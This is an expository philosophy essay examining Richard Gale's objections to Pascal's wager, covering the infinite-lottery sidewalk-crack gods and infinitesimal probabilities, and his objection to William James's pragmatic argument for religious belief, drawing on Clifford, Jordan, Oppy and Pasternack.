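# Richard Gale's Critique of Pascal's Wager and Other Pragmatic Arguments for Belief in God

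## Pascal's wager and the question Gale asks about it

A pragmatic argument for belief in God is an argument that people should believe in God because believing has good consequences. It is not a proof that God exists. The best-known example is Pascal's wager, which the French mathematician Blaise Pascal sketched in the seventeenth-century notes that became his *Pensées*. Pascal argued that belief is the better bet because the believer could gain an infinitely happy afterlife and can lose only something finite. The American philosopher William James defended religious belief on different practical grounds in his 1896 essay "The Will to Believe". The philosopher Richard Gale devoted the last chapter of *On the Nature and Existence of God* (1991) to such arguments and rejected both Pascal's and James's.

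### Epistemic and pragmatic reasons

Suppose a student has taken an exam and must wait two weeks for the result. She remembers her answers, and most of them agree with the textbook. This gives her an epistemic reason to believe that she passed, a reason to think the proposition true. She also knows that she would sleep better during the wait if she believed it. This gives her a pragmatic reason, a reason to want the belief whether or not it is true. If her answers had been poor, she would have had an epistemic reason to believe that she failed but still a pragmatic reason to believe that she passed.

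The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* sets out the general pattern of pragmatic arguments. If doing something helps to bring about a result that is in your interest, you have a reason to do it. Cultivating a belief is an action, so if holding a belief would benefit you, you can have good reason to cultivate it even when you have little evidence for it.

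The same entry also distinguishes "truth-independent" from "truth-dependent" pragmatic reasons. The student's reason is truth-independent because she will sleep better if she believes she passed, whether or not she did. Pascal offers a truth-dependent reason, since the believer receives the reward only if God exists. Anyone weighing such a reward has to consider how likely it is, and Pascal does so using what decision theorists now call expected utility.

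### Expected utility

The expected utility of an act is the value of each of its possible outcomes multiplied by the probability of that outcome, added up. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Elizabeth Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, illustrate it with a bet on a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, you receive $10; if it lands tails, you pay $1. Assume that you care only about the money and value every dollar equally. Then the two options come out as follows:

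- Take the bet: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5
- Decline the bet: (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 0) = 0

According to expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, the rational option is the one with the highest total, so you should take the bet.

If the coin is biased and lands heads with probability *p*, the expected utility of betting is 10*p* − (1 − *p*), or 11*p* − 1, so the bet is worth making only if *p* is above 1/11. A larger prize lowers this threshold. If heads pays a million dollars, the bet is worth making at any probability above roughly one in a million. But for any finite prize, some probabilities are too small to justify risking the dollar. Pascal's wager depends on an infinite prize, for which there is no such threshold.

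### The wager

Pascal never finished the *Pensées*, and the wager passage, headed "Infinite—nothing", survives as two sheets of paper full of corrections and insertions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* distinguishes four arguments in it. Philosophers usually mean the third when they refer to Pascal's wager.

Pascal develops the wager in three arguments. He starts by claiming that reason cannot settle whether God exists and that nobody can avoid betting on the question. His first argument is that someone who bets on God has everything to gain and nothing to lose. He then imagines an opponent who replies, "I may perhaps wager too much." A religious life requires sacrifices, and if there is no God the believer has made them for nothing. Pascal responds by treating the believer's life as a stake and comparing the choice to a game at even odds. A player who can stake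 one life for an even chance of three would be foolish to refuse, since the chance is worth one and a half lives on average. An eternity of happiness is worth far more than three lives, so the case for betting on God is even stronger. This second argument assumes that God's existence is as likely as not, which many readers would deny. The third argument drops that assumption, because the exact odds no longer matter when the prize is infinite.

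In its modern form this third argument has three premises:

1. *The payoffs.* Either God exists or God does not, and you can wager for God or against. Wagering for God brings an infinite reward if God exists. Every other outcome has some finite value.
2. *The probability.* Rationality requires you to give a positive probability to God's existence.
3. *The rule.* Rationality requires you to choose the act with the greatest expected utility, when there is one.

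The table below shows the payoffs. In it, *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are finite numbers of any size, positive or negative, and *p* is the probability you assign to God's existence.

| | God exists (*p*) | God does not exist (1 − *p*) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ | ∞ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ | finite |

The calculation needs two rules for arithmetic with infinity. Adding any real number to ∞ leaves ∞, and so does multiplying ∞ by any positive real number. Hence:

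- Wager for God: (*p* × ∞) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₁) = ∞
- Wager against God: (*p* × *f*₂) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₃) = some finite number

Premise 3 therefore selects wagering for God over the other option. The result is the same whether *p* is one half or one in a billion, and however much a person gives up in this life for religion, so long as the loss is finite. The argument thus applies even to an atheist who thinks God very unlikely.

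Critics have disputed each entry in the table. The many-gods objection, for instance, is that the table omits rival gods who might also offer infinite rewards. Pascal's interpreters disagree about the value of *f*₂, the fate of someone who bets against a God who exists. Some take him to mean an infinitely bad damnation, but Hájek and Jackson think a finite value fits the text better, because Pascal writes that God's justice to the outcast is less vast than his mercy to the elect. The disagreement makes little difference to the basic calculation, since a value of minus infinity would only make wagering against God look worse.

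Two kinds of doubter may escape the calculation. The first rejects the second premise and gives God's existence a probability of exactly zero. By the usual convention zero times infinity is zero, so the infinite reward doesn't count for this person, and the choice depends only on how *f*₁ compares with *f*₃, the values of a religious and an irreligious life in a world without God. Nothing in the wager shows that the religious life is better. Pascal's defenders reply that a probability of zero looks dogmatic, since the evidence against God could hardly be that decisive. The second doubter gives God's existence an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. This satisfies the second premise as worded above, but the rule that ∞ multiplied by any positive real number is ∞ does not cover infinitesimals. An infinite reward multiplied by an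 infinitesimal probability can be finite, depending on the sizes of the two. Pascal seems to have seen the difficulty, for he specifies "a chance of gain against a finite number of chances of loss".

In what follows, wagering for God means taking steps that tend to produce belief. Few people can believe something simply by deciding to, and Pascal's imaginary opponent protests that he is "so made that I cannot believe". Pascal advises him to do what earlier converts did: take holy water, have masses said, act in every way like a believer, and let the belief come. Pascal has in mind a way of life that lasts until death, and on his account anyone who does not take it up has wagered against God. If the method works, the person acquires a self-induced belief, one he has deliberately caused in himself for reasons other than evidence of its truth.

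The calculation therefore ends in a recommendation about how to act, but what benefits a person most may differ from what they ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the wager notes that rationality in the sense of premise 3 might require you to wager for God while another standard, such as morality, required you not to. Hájek and Jackson likewise distinguish practical rationality, which concerns fitting means to ends, from epistemic rationality, which concerns reaching truth and avoiding error. Someone could therefore accept the whole calculation and still doubt that it justifies believing in God.

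### Gale's book

Gale wrote *On the Nature and Existence of God* in response to what he calls in its introduction a "startling resurgence of theism" within philosophy over the previous thirty years or so. The leaders of this revival, William Alston, Alvin Plantinga and Richard Swinburne, were analytic philosophers. Many people thought analytic philosophy was hostile to religion because some of its earlier movements had dismissed talk of God as meaningless. Gale uses the tools of analytic philosophy against the revival leaders' arguments. The first half of the book examines attempts to find a contradiction in the concept of God, and the second examines arguments for belief. Cambridge University Press published the book in 1991 and reissued it in 2016. The chapter on pragmatic arguments ends on page 387 of the first edition and occupies pages 295 to 332 of the second.

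Gale leaves out inductive arguments, which try to show that God's existence is more or less probable. Examples are the argument for God from the order and beauty of nature and the argument against God from the amount of evil in the world. He says such arguments need someone "steeped in probability and confirmation theory, which eliminates me". He therefore does not estimate how likely God's existence is. That would usually be a serious gap in a study of whether belief is rational, but it matters less for the wager, which needs only a real-number probability above zero.

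One of Gale's earlier conclusions does bear on that minimum. Benedikt Göcke, reviewing the 2016 edition in *Reading Religion*, quotes him as holding that a God conceived as existing necessarily "does not and cannot exist". A reader who was completely certain of this would give such a God a probability of zero, and the wager would give her no reason to believe. But Gale responds that theists should drop necessary existence from their concept of God, and a person can accept his argument and still give the revised God a positive probability. The earlier chapters therefore do not refute the wager, and it needs a separate answer.

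### The conditional question

In the last chapter, "Pragmatic Arguments", Gale asks whether, if belief in God did on balance have "desirable consequences", those consequences would be enough to justify a person in believing, in the sense of giving her "a sufficient reason" to believe. He opens the chapter by setting aside the question of whether individuals and societies are in fact better off with religious faith. Religion's record is mixed, he says, and we have no way of determining whether things would have gone better without it.

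Put this way, the question does not depend on facts about religion's effects. A survey showing that churchgoers live longer would support the "if" part of the conditional, and a history of religious wars would count against it, but neither would answer Gale's question. The word "sufficient" also sets a high standard. The student waiting for her exam result plainly has some reason to want to believe that she passed. Gale would ask whether better sleep is enough by itself to justify that belief.

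Gale writes that since it is reasonable to promote one's own interests and those of morality, good consequences of either sort can justify believing. A strict evidentialist, who holds that only evidence can ever justify a belief, would reject Pascal's argument without considering the payoffs. Because Gale allows for pragmatic justification, he has to examine the arguments themselves.

Gale divides pragmatic arguments for belief in God into arguments from prudence and arguments from morality. Arguments from prudence appeal to the believer's needs, wants or interests, and his main example is Pascal's wager. Arguments from morality appeal to either of two moral benefits. Belief in God might make it possible to engage in morality at all, in the sense of following moral rules even against one's own interests, or it might make the believer or the believer's society morally better. The main argument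 from morality he considers is William James's. He gives morality much more room than prudence. According to the index to the 2016 edition, prudence takes up pages 296 to 304 and morality pages 304 to 332. The book reuses large parts of his 1980 article "William James and the Ethics of Belief".

The two kinds of argument are also open to different objections. Pascal's case rests on a calculation, so an opponent can dispute the probabilities, the payoffs or the rule that combines them. The objection to an argument from moral benefits is that causing oneself to believe without adequate evidence may itself be morally wrong, whatever good comes of it.

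Gale summarises Immanuel Kant's famous argument from morality but does not assess it. Kant held that morality binds us through the categorical imperative, a command that applies to everyone regardless of what they want. In Gale's summary, Kant argues that obeying this command makes sense only if we assume that a God exists who will reward the obedient with happiness, since this life rarely does. Gale classes this with the arguments that belief makes moral practice possible. He says that discussing it would lead too deep into the nature of morality, and adds, "nor am I up to tackling it". His case against arguments from morality is therefore incomplete by his own account, and a defender of Kant's version could accept all of it.

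## Gale's objections to Pascal: rival gods and infinite rewards

The wager's table has one column for God's existence and one for everything else. The second column covers many possibilities, including gods who would reward different people. Denis Diderot made this point in the eighteenth century when he wrote, "An Imam could reason just as well this way." This many-gods objection takes three forms, and the argument philosophers attribute to Gale relies on only one.

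### Three forms of the many-gods objection

Suppose that one possible god saves only Christians and another saves only Muslims, and that each has some positive real-number probability. Becoming a Christian and becoming a Muslim then both have infinite expected utility, so the rule of maximising expected utility cannot choose between them. The problem is worse if each god also sends the other's followers to an infinitely bad hell. Jackson and Rogers (2019) point out in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager* that both expected utilities then become ∞ − ∞, which has no definite value.

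Such ties arise only between gods who offer infinite rewards and make conflicting demands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* suggest that Kali and Odin can be excluded because they offer no infinite reward. James Cargile imagined a different god for every real number, each of whom likes contemplating that number more than anything else. These gods create no ties either if they save anyone whose belief is otherwise adequate.

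If Christianity and Islam tie, atheism is still the worst bet. Craig Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, considers adding an inclusive god who saves everybody. This gives atheism infinite expected utility too, but Pascal's defender can reply that atheism is riskier, because the atheist wins only if the inclusive god exists, while the Christian also wins if the Christian-favouring god does.

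The possibility of a perverse god removes this advantage. Duncan's example is a god who saves sceptics and annihilates believers. The atheist only has to admit that this god's probability is above zero. Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober imagine a case without a god, in which undiscovered laws of nature give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain.

The objections from ties and perverse gods do not challenge Pascal's arithmetic, but an objector can instead argue that the probabilities are too small for it to apply. If there are infinitely many possible gods and no reason to favour any of them, each may have only an infinitesimal probability, and wagering for one may not have infinite expected utility.

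### The sidewalk-crack gods

Gale's objection belongs with the infinitesimal form. Lawrence Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, traces to pages 349–351 of Gale's 1991 edition the example of a god who requires us to step on every third sidewalk crack. Change the number and you have another possible god, so there is no end to them. Secondhand accounts say that Gale compares these gods to the tickets in an infinite lottery. Pasternack does not mention the lottery, so that part of the attribution is less secure. With the lottery included, the argument goes roughly as follows:

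1. The wager works only if the probability of God's existence is large enough to give an infinite expected utility when multiplied by an infinite reward.
2. The reason for giving God's existence a positive probability is that it is logically possible.
3. Infinitely many other gods are logically possible too, such as one for each number of sidewalk cracks, and each would give an infinite reward to those who met its own demand.
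4. Logical possibility favours none of these gods over the others, so they are all equally probable.
5. Each god therefore resembles one ticket in a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets, and has only an infinitesimal chance of existing.
6. An infinitesimal chance is too small for the wager.

The argument relies on a gap in a common defence of the wager. Many philosophers accept regularity, the principle that only contradictions should have probability zero. This seems to give Pascal the positive probability he needs, but a person who gives God's existence an infinitesimal probability also satisfies the principle.

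The argument involves neither a perverse god nor a tie at infinity between the gods. The wagers would tie if each god had a positive real-number probability, but the argument makes each probability infinitesimal. Pascal's calculation then no longer guarantees an infinite result for any of the wagers, so the argument cannot also include the claim that they tie at infinity.

### Infinite rewards at infinitesimal odds

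The last step does not follow from the others. Let the reward be *H* and the chance of receiving it 1/*K*, where *H* and *K* are both infinite numbers. In some number systems, such as the hyperreals, one can multiply and divide infinite numbers much like ordinary ones. The expected value is then *H*/*K*, which depends on how the two infinities compare.

| Reward and odds | Expected value of the reward |
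|---|---|
| *H* = *K* | 1 |
| *H* = *K*² | *K*, which is infinite |
| *K* = *H*² | 1/*H*, which is infinitesimal |

To decide whether to wager, a person must also count the costs of religious life if there is no God. Suppose those costs are five units of utility. When *H* = *K*, the chance of salvation is worth only one unit, so the wager is a bad bet. When *H* = *K*², the chance is worth infinitely more than the cost. When *K* = *H*², the chance is worth so little that any real cost outweighs it.

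Infinitesimal odds therefore do not defeat the wager by themselves. Gale needs a further premise about the size of the reward, and it is hard to see what would justify one. Graham Oppy, in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, argues that there is no satisfactory way to pick a value for the product of an infinite and an infinitesimal quantity. He compares the problem to dividing an infinite set into infinitely many groups of equal size. With the whole numbers, each group could contain one number, two numbers or infinitely many.

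Pascal considers a wager with "an infinity of chances, of which one only would be for you". He thinks it would still be right to bet if the prize were "an infinity of an infinitely happy life". Read literally, that prize is infinite in both duration and daily happiness. If heaven lasts an infinite number of days, *K*, and each day contains *K* units of happiness, the total is *K*², and the expected value is infinite even at odds of one in *K*. Jackson and Rogers, however, assume that a finite being cannot feel infinite happiness at any one moment. If each of the *K* days then contained at most ten units of happiness, the expected value at the same odds would be no more than ten.

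A defender who chooses *H* = *K*² also has to give up part of Pascal's view of salvation. Pascal writes that "Unity added to infinity adds nothing to it", which fits a salvation that nothing could improve. In the hyperreals, *H* + 1 is greater than *H*, so there could always be a better heaven. Even without the extra premise, the argument somewhat weakens Pascal's case, because he wanted a result that holds whatever the odds. At infinitesimal odds, the result depends on a comparison of infinities that neither he nor his critics know how to make.

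### A fair lottery with infinitely many tickets

The comparison with a lottery has its own difficulty, because standard probability theory can't assign equal chances to the tickets in an endless lottery. In that theory, chances are real numbers, and the chances of separate outcomes add up to the chance that one of them occurs, even when the outcomes form an endless list. If every ticket had a one in a thousand chance of winning, any 1,001 tickets would have a combined chance greater than 1, which is impossible. Any smaller positive chance leads to the same problem with more tickets. If every ticket had a chance of zero, the chances would add up to zero, although some ticket is certain to win. Norton (2017), in *How to Build an Infinite Lottery Machine*, accordingly writes that reasoning about such a lottery requires "novel extensions of probability".

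Infinitesimals are one such extension, and a lottery example supports using them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* describes a case from Storrs McCall and D. M. Armstrong in which God draws a number fairly from all the positive integers and the winner receives eternal salvation. You may have either tickets 1 to 100 or tickets 101 to 1,000,000. The larger bundle seems plainly better, but both bundles have a zero chance of winning if each ticket does. If each ticket has an infinitesimal chance of 1/*K*, the larger bundle's chance is 999,900/*K* and the smaller's is 100/*K*.

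One could also drop the assumption that the gods are equally probable. The one-crack god could have a probability of 1/4, the two-crack god 1/8, the three-crack god 1/16, and so on, with the remaining 1/2 for there being no such god. Every god then has a positive real-number probability, as standard probability theory allows. But every wager again has infinite expected utility, so the objection is once more that the wagers tie.

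The objection therefore depends heavily on the claim that the gods are equally probable. This is plausible for the sidewalk-crack gods, since nothing seems to make the two-crack god likelier than the nine-crack god, but it is contested for Pascal's God. Oppy says in *Pascal's Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)* that atheists and agnostics typically find hardly more reason to believe in the traditional Christian God than in countless alternatives. However, Pascal's wager escapes the lottery only if his God is infinitely more probable than each rival. Being twice as probable would only raise the expected value from *H*/*K* to 2*H*/*K*. If his God had a probability of one in a thousand, wagering for him would have infinite expected utility, however many gods shared the remaining probability.

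### Tradition and simplicity

Jeff Jordan has tried to justify this kind of special treatment. In *Pascal's Wager Revisited* (1998) he argues that when a "cooked-up" theology has nothing in its favour beyond logical possibility, a person may give it a probability of zero. He compares such a theology to the proposition that someone named Jones had no parents, which is logically possible but which Jones can reasonably rule out. A clever bookmaker could offer someone with such probabilities a set of apparently fair bets on which she is bound to lose. Jordan thinks she can accept this, since the bookmaker would have to be nearly omniscient.

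Elsewhere Jordan proposes that a hypothesis deserves attention only if a living tradition backs it. In Pasternack's account, Jordan reasons that generations of our epistemic peers, people as well placed to judge as we are, have examined the traditional religions. Nobody has examined the sidewalk-crack gods in this way.

Pasternack defends the wager but rejects this test. Thomas Aquinas may have been as intelligent as Isaac Newton, but he did not know what Newton knew, so he was not Newton's epistemic peer. Many claims that survived centuries of scrutiny have turned out false, such as the claim that demons spread disease. The test would also have told the first Christians to dismiss Christianity, which had no tradition behind it yet. And an atheist, whom the wager is supposed to persuade, has little reason to trust religious traditions.

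Paul Saka adds in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection* (2001) that the test would not save the wager even if it were fair, because Buddhism and other sincerely held religions pass it. James Franklin replies that Pascal was writing for worldly Parisians of 1660 who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Saka answers, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that those Parisians knew about Judaism, Islam, several kinds of Protestantism and the paganism of Greece and Rome.

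Jordan can accept a tie among traditional religions, since his aim is to show that some form of theism is a better bet than atheism. If one accepts his test, it rules out the sidewalk-crack gods. But by the same reasoning, an atheist who sees nothing in favour of Christianity beyond its logical possibility may set its probability to zero and escape the wager.

William Lycan and George Schlesinger rely on simplicity instead. When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists prefer the simplest. Lycan and Schlesinger argue that the simplest god is an absolutely perfect one, because perfection implies all the other attributes theologians traditionally give God. A god who cares about sidewalk cracks raises questions, such as why cracks and why that number, and answering them makes the hypothesis more complicated.

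This is a better reply to the sidewalk-crack gods than the appeal to tradition, since an atheist can accept the standard. It helps less against perverse gods, because God's perfection does not tell us whom God saves. Duncan argues that our uncertainty about God's existence extends to what God requires for salvation, and a perfect being might save everyone, including honest unbelievers, or prefer honest unbelievers to people who believed for a reward. Simplicity would also have to make the perfect god infinitely more probable than each rival, which a general preference for simple theories does not show. The index to *On the Nature and Existence of God* lists Lycan and Schlesinger on page 301 of the 2016 edition, so Gale considers their defence in some way. It also lists a "paradox" of absolute perfection in the first chapters, which suggests that he would not regard a perfect god as a straightforward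 hypothesis.

### Breaking ties by probability

Schlesinger has a separate answer to the tie. He says that when several options have infinite expected utility, we should choose the one most likely to bring the infinite reward. Duncan gives an example that makes this rule attractive. An urn contains a million marbles, all black except for one white one. One ticket gives you infinite happiness if someone draws a black marble, and the other gives it if someone draws the white one. Both tickets have infinite expected utility, but nobody would be indifferent between them.

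The rule also handles a problem that arises even without rival gods. Antony Duff and Alan Hájek noticed that tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God has infinite expected utility, since half of infinity is infinity. The same is true of wagering only if your lottery ticket wins. Schlesinger's rule favours wagering outright, which gives the best chance of salvation. Roy Sorensen objects that the rule is ad hoc, because it lacks the theoretical support that expected utility has. That seems a minor drawback when the alternative is to treat the two urn tickets as equally good. The rule does not address infinitesimal probabilities, for which the expected utilities may not be infinite.

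More seriously for Pascal, the rule makes evidence matter again. Duncan, who represents salvation by an enormous finite number, calculates that Christian belief beats unbelief for practical purposes only if a Christian-favouring god is more probable than a sceptic-favouring one. Only the Christian-favouring god has scriptural testimony in its favour, from the New Testament. Duncan answers that the Gospels contradict one another and that their writers were not eyewitnesses and worked decades after the events. He concludes that a responsible person should not consider the Christian-favouring god more probable. Weak testimony is still some evidence, so his conclusion also needs moral considerations that favour the other god. He cites David Hume's suggestion that a god offended by human folly would be most indulgent towards philosophical sceptics, who suspend judgement about subjects beyond them.

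Paul Bartha tries to eliminate the rivals by a kind of natural selection among beliefs. As Oppy explains it, a person repeatedly raises her probability for gods who are good bets and lowers it for the others, until the probabilities stop changing. In one example, a jealous god saves only its own followers and a very nice god saves everyone. Each has probability 1/2, and salvation scores 1 while anything else scores 0. Betting on the jealous god scores 1, because both gods save its followers. Betting on the nice god scores 1/2. Bartha multiplies each god's probability by the score for betting on it and divides by the average score, here 3/4. The jealous god's probability rises to 2/3, then to 6/7, and approaches 1.

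Perverse gods can shift the probabilities towards atheism instead, so Bartha also requires the probabilities to remain stable when new gods are added to the table. His method assumes finitely many possibilities with real-number probabilities, so it does not apply to Gale's lottery. It also lets the size of a god's reward affect how likely that god is to exist, and anyone who thinks only evidence should affect this will reject the method.

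### Pasternack's limits on the table

Pasternack looks for ways to remove rivals using only what a person must already accept in order to wager. He proposes four:

- *Stable payoffs.* A trickster god such as Loki might reward one follower and refuse another on a whim. Nobody can enter a payoff for choosing such a god.
- *Payoffs that depend on the choice.* If a god saves everyone, you gain nothing by betting on that god in particular.
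- *Trust in one's own reasoning.* A person who bets on a deceiving god who corrupts her arithmetic has no reason to trust the calculation that led her to the bet.
- *A just universe.* Kant held that practical reasoning presupposes a world in which happiness ultimately matches moral worth. If so, a person cannot consistently bet on a god who ignores virtue and rewards a trivial act.

The requirement of a just universe is aimed at gods like Gale's. Pasternack also considers whether such a god's demand might really be the most important thing in life. A person who accepted that would have to admit that her sense of value was hopelessly wrong, so she could not trust her own comparison of the payoffs.

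These limits show why a sincere wagerer might refuse to choose certain gods, but a god can affect the expected utilities without anyone choosing it. A possible trickster or deceiver might punish Christians, and that possibility affects the value of being a Christian. Duncan's atheist likewise benefits from the sceptic-favouring god without believing in it. Pasternack acknowledges that his appeal to justice depends on Kant being right. Even if Kant is right, a just god might reward honest doubt. Pasternack wants critics to test each invented god against the conditions of wagering, and he does not claim a complete rebuttal. The sidewalk-crack gods do much worse on that test than a god who values intellectual honesty.

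### Belief by choice and belief for reward

Gale also discusses whether belief is voluntary, a topic the index of the 2016 edition lists at page 296, where his treatment of Pascal begins. Oppy doubts that the religious practice Pascal recommends is enough, since on Pascal's theology perhaps only actual belief earns the infinite reward. Even then, practice can have infinite expected utility. If it has a one in ten chance of producing belief, a tenth of an infinite expected utility is still infinite. But a person who practises and never comes to believe may have made the sacrifices for nothing even if God exists.

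Another objection, suggested by William James, is that God might not reward people who tried to believe for the mercenary reasons Pascal gives. Schlesinger replies that salvation is a pleasure "of the most exalted kind", and that wanting it is at worst "a noble greed". Oppy observes that people who care above all about their own happiness do not usually find it in this life, and asks why the next life should be different.

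The index has an entry for the relation of means and ends "as an integral unity" on page 303, near the end of Gale's discussion of prudence. The phrase suggests a means that is part of its end, as spending time with a friend is part of the friendship and not just a way to get it. If faith is related to salvation in this way, someone who regards faith purely as a means of reaching heaven does not yet have what religion values. The index does not show how Gale applied the idea to Pascal, and a defender of the wager could use it too. A person who starts going to mass for the reward may come to love God for other reasons, and her original motive might then matter no more than that of someone who made a lifelong friend while looking for a business contact.

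## Gale's objection to James: the duty not to induce unsupported beliefs

William James called Pascal's wager "a regular clincher" for someone already inclined to believe. His own argument, in "The Will to Believe", does not need to assume an infinite reward or favour one religion. Jeff Jordan points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that James only has to show that belief in God is one of several beliefs that bring a certain benefit, so the many-gods objection is less damaging to his argument. James's opponents thought it wrong to believe in God without evidence, whatever the benefits.

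### Clifford's rule

The English mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford held that believing anything on insufficient evidence is wrong "always, everywhere, and for any one". His best-known example, reprinted in Pepperdine University's *The Will to Believe*, is a shipowner who suspects his ship is unsafe. He stifles his doubts, sends the ship to sea full of emigrants and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford says that the man's sincerity is no excuse, since his evidence gave him "no right to believe" that the ship was sound, and that he would have been just as guilty if it had arrived safely.

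Clifford admits that a single unsupported belief may do no great harm. He worries that people who allow themselves such beliefs become credulous, and that a credulous society will lose the habit of testing things and "sink back into savagery". Jordan observes that this is itself a pragmatic argument, since it defends a rule about belief by the good consequences of following it.

### James's exception

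James agrees that we should follow the evidence when it settles a question. He objects to the rule for cases in which the evidence is silent and the choice has three features:

- *Living.* Both hypotheses are real candidates for belief. The person has no compelling evidence against either, and each has some appeal.
- *Momentous.* Something important depends on the choice, or the person cannot easily reverse it or may never face it again.
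- *Forced.* The person cannot avoid choosing. James thinks religion is like this, because someone who suspends judgement misses the benefits of faith just as surely as someone who rejects it.

James calls a choice with all three features a genuine option. When the evidence cannot settle a genuine option, he says, we may let our "passional nature" (our hopes, fears and desires) decide it.

James's argument starts from the fact that our two intellectual aims, gaining truths and avoiding errors, can conflict. Someone who never believes anything without sufficient evidence avoids many errors but also misses some truths. James thinks this policy is irrational if it would permanently cut us off from certain kinds of truth, and he describes two such kinds.

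Some truths depend on people believing them beforehand. A group can cooperate only if each member does his part trusting that the others will do theirs. If everyone waited for proof that the others were reliable, nobody would start, so there would be no cooperation and no evidence of it. In other cases, only the evidence for a truth depends on belief. A person who stays aloof until others prove their goodwill is unlikely to make friends, and so never sees the evidence that a warmer person would. James suggests that God may be like a possible friend, and that we may get evidence of him only if we meet him halfway.

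Allen Wood objects that any rule restricting belief, including James's own rule that passion may decide only genuine options, might shut us off from some truths. Jordan replies that James relies on actual cases of this, friendship and cooperation, rather than on the mere possibility. The reply works against Wood, but the examples may show less than James wants. I can treat a stranger warmly, or do my share of a joint task, while unsure how the other person will respond. The examples clearly support acting before the evidence is in, but they support believing only if the action would fail without belief.

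### The argument from moral personhood

Suppose James is right that Clifford's rule costs us some truths. Gale's objection is that this does not give anyone an adequate moral reason to cause the belief in himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that James fails "to show that one can have a sufficient moral reason" for inducing an epistemically unsupported belief. In Jordan's report, the argument behind the objection runs roughly as follows:

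1. A morally responsible person must have good reasons for each of his beliefs.
2. Someone who deliberately induces a belief that the evidence does not support has no good reason to think it true, and so undermines his standing as a responsible person.
3. There is therefore a weighty moral duty not to induce such beliefs.
4. Inducing one is permissible only if some moral reason is strong enough to override the duty.
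5. James supplies no such reason.
6. James has therefore not shown that inducing religious belief is permissible.

The encyclopedia cites the quotation as "Gale 1990, 283", which cannot be right. Alvin Plantinga's *A Killer Argument?* places Gale's discussion of religious experience at page 285 and after in the 1991 edition, and the chapter on pragmatic arguments comes later. Page 283 of the 2016 edition is also in the chapter on religious experience. The most likely explanation is a misprint for 383, four pages before the end of the 1991 text. Jordan (2022) also says in *Notes to Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* that his summary of the objection is incomplete.

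The shipowner example shows why responsibility might require reasons. When we hold him responsible for the deaths, we expect him to be able to explain why he let the ship sail. He can say that he believed it was sound. If we ask why he believed that, he can only say that he made himself believe it because it suited him. By doing so, he made himself unable to justify letting the ship sail.

The index to the 2016 edition of *On the Nature and Existence of God* suggests that Gale develops the idea at some length. It lists persons' moral responsibility (pages 319–327) and rationality (320–323), freedom (318 and 324), and deliberation (325–327). The natural connection is that a responsible person acts freely, acting freely involves deliberating, and deliberating means weighing reasons. Someone who induces a belief in himself for its benefits later deliberates with a belief he did not reach by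 weighing reasons for its truth.

This gives the duty a different basis from Clifford's. If Clifford's worry is about a credulous society, it is hard for him to condemn a private belief that makes one person happier and spreads to nobody else. Gale's argument still applies to such a belief, because the damage is to the believer's own standing as a person.

The first premise is too strong as worded. Most people have forgotten how they learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and they are not irresponsible for still believing it. But the argument needs only a weaker premise, that a responsible person does not deliberately give himself beliefs he cannot defend. The objection then applies to Pascal's convert, who takes holy water in order to believe, and to anyone who uses James's essay to justify doing the same, but not to someone who grew up religious and never chose to be.

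### The extraterrestrials' pill

Jordan answers the objection with a thought experiment. Extraterrestrials abduct Clifford and tell him that they will destroy humanity unless he acquires and keeps a belief that lacks adequate evidence. When Clifford protests that nobody can believe at will, they give him pills that each produce the belief for 24 hours. Jordan thinks it obvious that Clifford would do nothing wrong by taking them. He adds that Clifford would not be irrational either, since doing one's moral duty is never irrational.

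This is a convincing counterexample to Clifford's rule, which allows no exceptions. It would also refute Gale if he thought the duty in step 3 was absolute. But a weighty duty can have exceptions. I may break a promise to meet you for lunch if I have to take an injured stranger to hospital, and this does not show that promises aren't binding. Jordan himself says that the verdict on the pills is obvious to consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and arguably plausible to anyone who thinks moral duties can be overridden.

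Gale's words suggest a duty of this kind. He allows at the start of *Pragmatic arguments* that good consequences can justify believing. If the duty were absolute, no good consequence could justify inducing an unsupported belief, and there would be little point in examining the consequences James describes. But Gale says this before the argument about personhood, and he could be granting it only to get the discussion started.

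If the duty can be outweighed, the pill case does not undermine step 5. Clifford has excellent evidence that taking the pills will save humanity, and the benefit does not depend on whether the belief they produce is true. James's religious believer is in a much weaker position, because the greatest good James has in mind is a relationship with God, which is possible only if God exists, and by hypothesis the evidence does not settle whether God exists.

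James does mention benefits that believers receive either way. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* he lists a new zest for life, a sense of safety and peace, and "a preponderance of loving affections" towards others. The last is a moral benefit, so step 5 is false if it means that James offers no moral reason at all. The dispute is then about how strong that reason is. If a belief made someone much kinder, that might justify some damage to his integrity, but he would first have to show that he could not become kinder another way.

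Robert Adams, for example, describes the moral benefit more exactly. He argues that people lose moral motivation unless they believe in a moral order, roughly one in which good can prevail over evil with more-than-human help and our own efforts still make a difference. Since losing motivation is morally bad, he concludes that accepting theism, which he thinks gives the best account of such an order, has a moral advantage. This is a better candidate for an overriding reason than zest or peace of mind. But belief in a moral order need not be belief in God, and many people without it stay committed to morality.

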